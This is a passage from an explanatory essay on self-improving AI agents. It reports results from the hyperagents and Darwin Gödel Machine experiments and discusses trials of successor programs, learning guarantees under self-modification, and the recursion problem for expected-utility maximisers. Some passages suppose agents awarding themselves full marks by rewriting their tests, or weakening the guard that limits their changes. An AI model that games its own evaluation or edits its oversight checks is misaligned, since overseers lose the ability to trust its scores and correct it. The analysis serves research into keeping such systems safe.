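- **Robot rewards:** writing a reward function to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward, and the final test was to make the robot raise its body as high as possible.
- **Grading:** marking solutions to mathematics problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

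They ran each method five times. On the full Polyglot set, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The next table gives median scores for paper review and robot rewards after 100 rounds, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
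| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

Hyperagents did significantly better than the version with a fixed meta agent on both tasks, but the zeros in the paper review column exaggerate the difference. The first agent scored 0.0 because it did not give its answers in the required format, and accepting almost every paper would be right about half the time. The fixed meta agent may have failed mainly because it never solved the format problem. An existing reviewing program scored 0.630. The difference between hyperagents and the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant, so the results show that an editable meta agent can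 replace a programmer's adaptations, but not that it clearly improves on them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the meta agents directly. They took hyperagents from the runs on paper review and robot rewards and gave them 50 rounds on grading, a task new to them. The meta agents could not change during these rounds, so the gain in task score measured how good they already were at editing.

| Parts taken from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading score |
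|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent. This is the best evidence in the paper that the editing procedure itself had improved, although the starting score was again 0.0 because of the answer format. The advantage was mostly speed. After 200 rounds with editable meta agents, hyperagents that started from the first agent reached 0.610 and those with earlier experience reached 0.640, not a significant difference.

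One change to the procedure resembles the solution to case 2, where the workshop machine should install a better version early and make parts on the last day. A meta agent added code that recommends fundamental changes to the agent when more than five rounds remain, and fixes for serious bugs and small, safe adjustments when two or fewer remain. No one had told the meta agent to write this rule, and it does not come from backward induction. Other meta agents added records of past scores and a memory of which changes had worked.

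### What each system keeps fixed

| System | What it can edit | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its heuristics | The user's role as judge |
| Success-story algorithm | The policy, including how it makes changes | The reward and the rule for undoing changes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and way of working | The language model, the tests, the choice of parents and the procedure that suggests changes |
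| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | The language model, the tests, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |

For hyperagents, the chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(score − m))) × 1/(1 + number of working children),

where m is the average of the three best scores in the archive. If m is 0.45, an agent that scores 0.50 and has four children gets a weight of about 0.12. An agent that scores 0.40 and has no children gets 0.38, so the system is three times as likely to pick the weaker agent.

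In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing a parent, which at first chose at random. The average score on paper review and robot rewards was 0.428 when the rule stayed random, 0.491 when the agents could change it, and 0.532 with the handwritten formula. The differences were not significant. The agents still could not change how the tests scored them. If they could, they might award themselves full marks, as Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent does when it installs a utility function that always gives 1.

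### Measuring a successor instead of predicting it

In case 4, the machine had to know what program q would choose before it could put a value on installing q. A trial reverses the order:

```
child = parent.edit(parent)
score = test(child)
```

The child already exists when the second line runs. The test runs the child on some tasks and counts the successes, without having it evaluate a successor of its own, and a time limit stops any run that goes on too long. The recursion never starts because no step needs its own result before it can finish.

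But the score measures less than the value that case 4 asked for. It covers the tasks the child can do now and leaves out what its descendants will do. The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that a good coder will also be good at improving itself. When Zhang and colleagues chose hyperagents for the grading experiment, they measured this ability more directly, by averaging how much each agent's descendants had improved on it. Each generation of distance multiplied the improvement by 0.6. If an agent scored 0.40 and its next three generations, with one agent in each, scored 0.50, 0.60 and 0.55, the result is

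(0.6 × 0.10 + 0.36 × 0.20 + 0.216 × 0.15)/3 ≈ 0.055.

This resembles the discounted values in the policy models, but the formula uses only numbers from existing descendants, so it cannot be used to value an agent that has none yet.

A trial can reveal some errors without anyone reading the code. The faulty upgrade with the wrong comparison sign would make about 12 parts in a 20-day trial, while the old machine would make about 24. The old machine or an engineer has to compare the totals, since the faulty evaluator might prefer the smaller one. Rare errors are harder to catch. If an event that permanently stops a successor from working has a probability of 0.001 per task, a trial of 200 tasks has an 18 per cent chance of revealing the problem. Tětek and colleagues showed how much an imperfect optimiser can lose by installing such a successor.

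### When learning guarantees survive

A finite test can also mislead an agent that changes the kinds of rules it can learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when such an agent keeps a standard guarantee from learning theory: with enough examples, the learner will probably find a rule almost as accurate as the best in its class. The number of examples needed must not depend on the process that generates them.

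The answer depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. Rules that answer "yes" above some cut-off and "no" below it can give a single point either label, but they cannot label the lower of two points "yes" and the higher one "no", so their VC dimension is 1. If the rules instead use the sign of a polynomial of degree up to d, the VC dimension is d + 1.

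Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds under self-modification if and only if the set of all rules the agent could reach, through changes its own policy would allow, has finite VC dimension. For example, an agent might raise the degree of its polynomials whenever this improves the fit to its data. With 20 examples, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any set of labels, even coin tosses, but it would still be right only half the time on new tosses. If nothing limits the degree, no number of examples is enough for the guarantee.

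One proposal is to accept a change only if it meets two conditions. First, the new class of rules must lie within a family of limited VC dimension, chosen before the agent sees the validation data, a separate set of examples used to check changes. Second, the error on those data must fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely measurement error and τ is the required improvement. If ε is 0.03 and τ is 0.02, the measured error must fall by 0.08. The old and new measurements could each be wrong by 0.03, so the true error has probably fallen by at least 0.02. If every accepted change lowers the true error by that much, an agent that starts with an error of 0.30, when the best possible is 0.10, can make at most ten changes.

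The Darwin Gödel Machine has no such rule. Limiting the length of its code would make the VC dimension finite, because a class of N rules has a VC dimension of at most log₂ N. But for programs of up to a million bytes, this bound is about 8 million, which is too large to be useful with 200 test tasks. The system may still work without this guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern machine learning often does far better than such worst-case results suggest. Their theorem also assumes that the examples are independent and come from an unchanging source.

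The two conditions protect the agent only if it cannot weaken them. Wang and colleagues write that if an agent can change its guardian, "the guardian must also be guarded". They do not claim to have solved this regress, but they suggest keeping the rule fixed, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the rule to come with a certificate that the limit still holds. The last option raises a problem similar to the one Yudkowsky described for a Gödel machine that replaces its own verifier.

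Their model avoids the recursion from 2006. The agent accepts a change only if it can prove an immediate rise in its utility, and this utility does not include the value of later changes.

### Trials and the claim about expected utility

Neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor a hyperagent is the classical maximiser that Yudkowsky described. The meta agent uses a language model to propose a change, and the surrounding program chooses parents by their scores. Neither calculates the expected utility of a change. The success of these programs therefore does not refute the claim that a maximiser runs into an infinite recursion when it tries to evaluate a change to its own decision procedure.

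It does not confirm the claim either. Zhang and colleagues gave up proofs because the effects of changing a program that uses a language model are too hard to derive. That difficulty would remain even if the change did not alter the editing code.

An expected utility maximiser could also use a trial to estimate a successor's value. Suppose the successor makes 32 parts in a 20-day trial, or 1.6 a day. If the workshop machine has 30 days left and installation takes one, it can value the successor at 29 × 1.6 = 46.4 parts and its present program at 30 × 1.2 = 36, without simulating the successor's code. But this estimate assumes that the successor will keep working as it did in the trial. If the successor can rewrite itself, the machine also needs probabilities for what those rewrites will do. If it tries to get them by simulating how the successor evaluates its rewrites, it returns to the problem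 in case 4.
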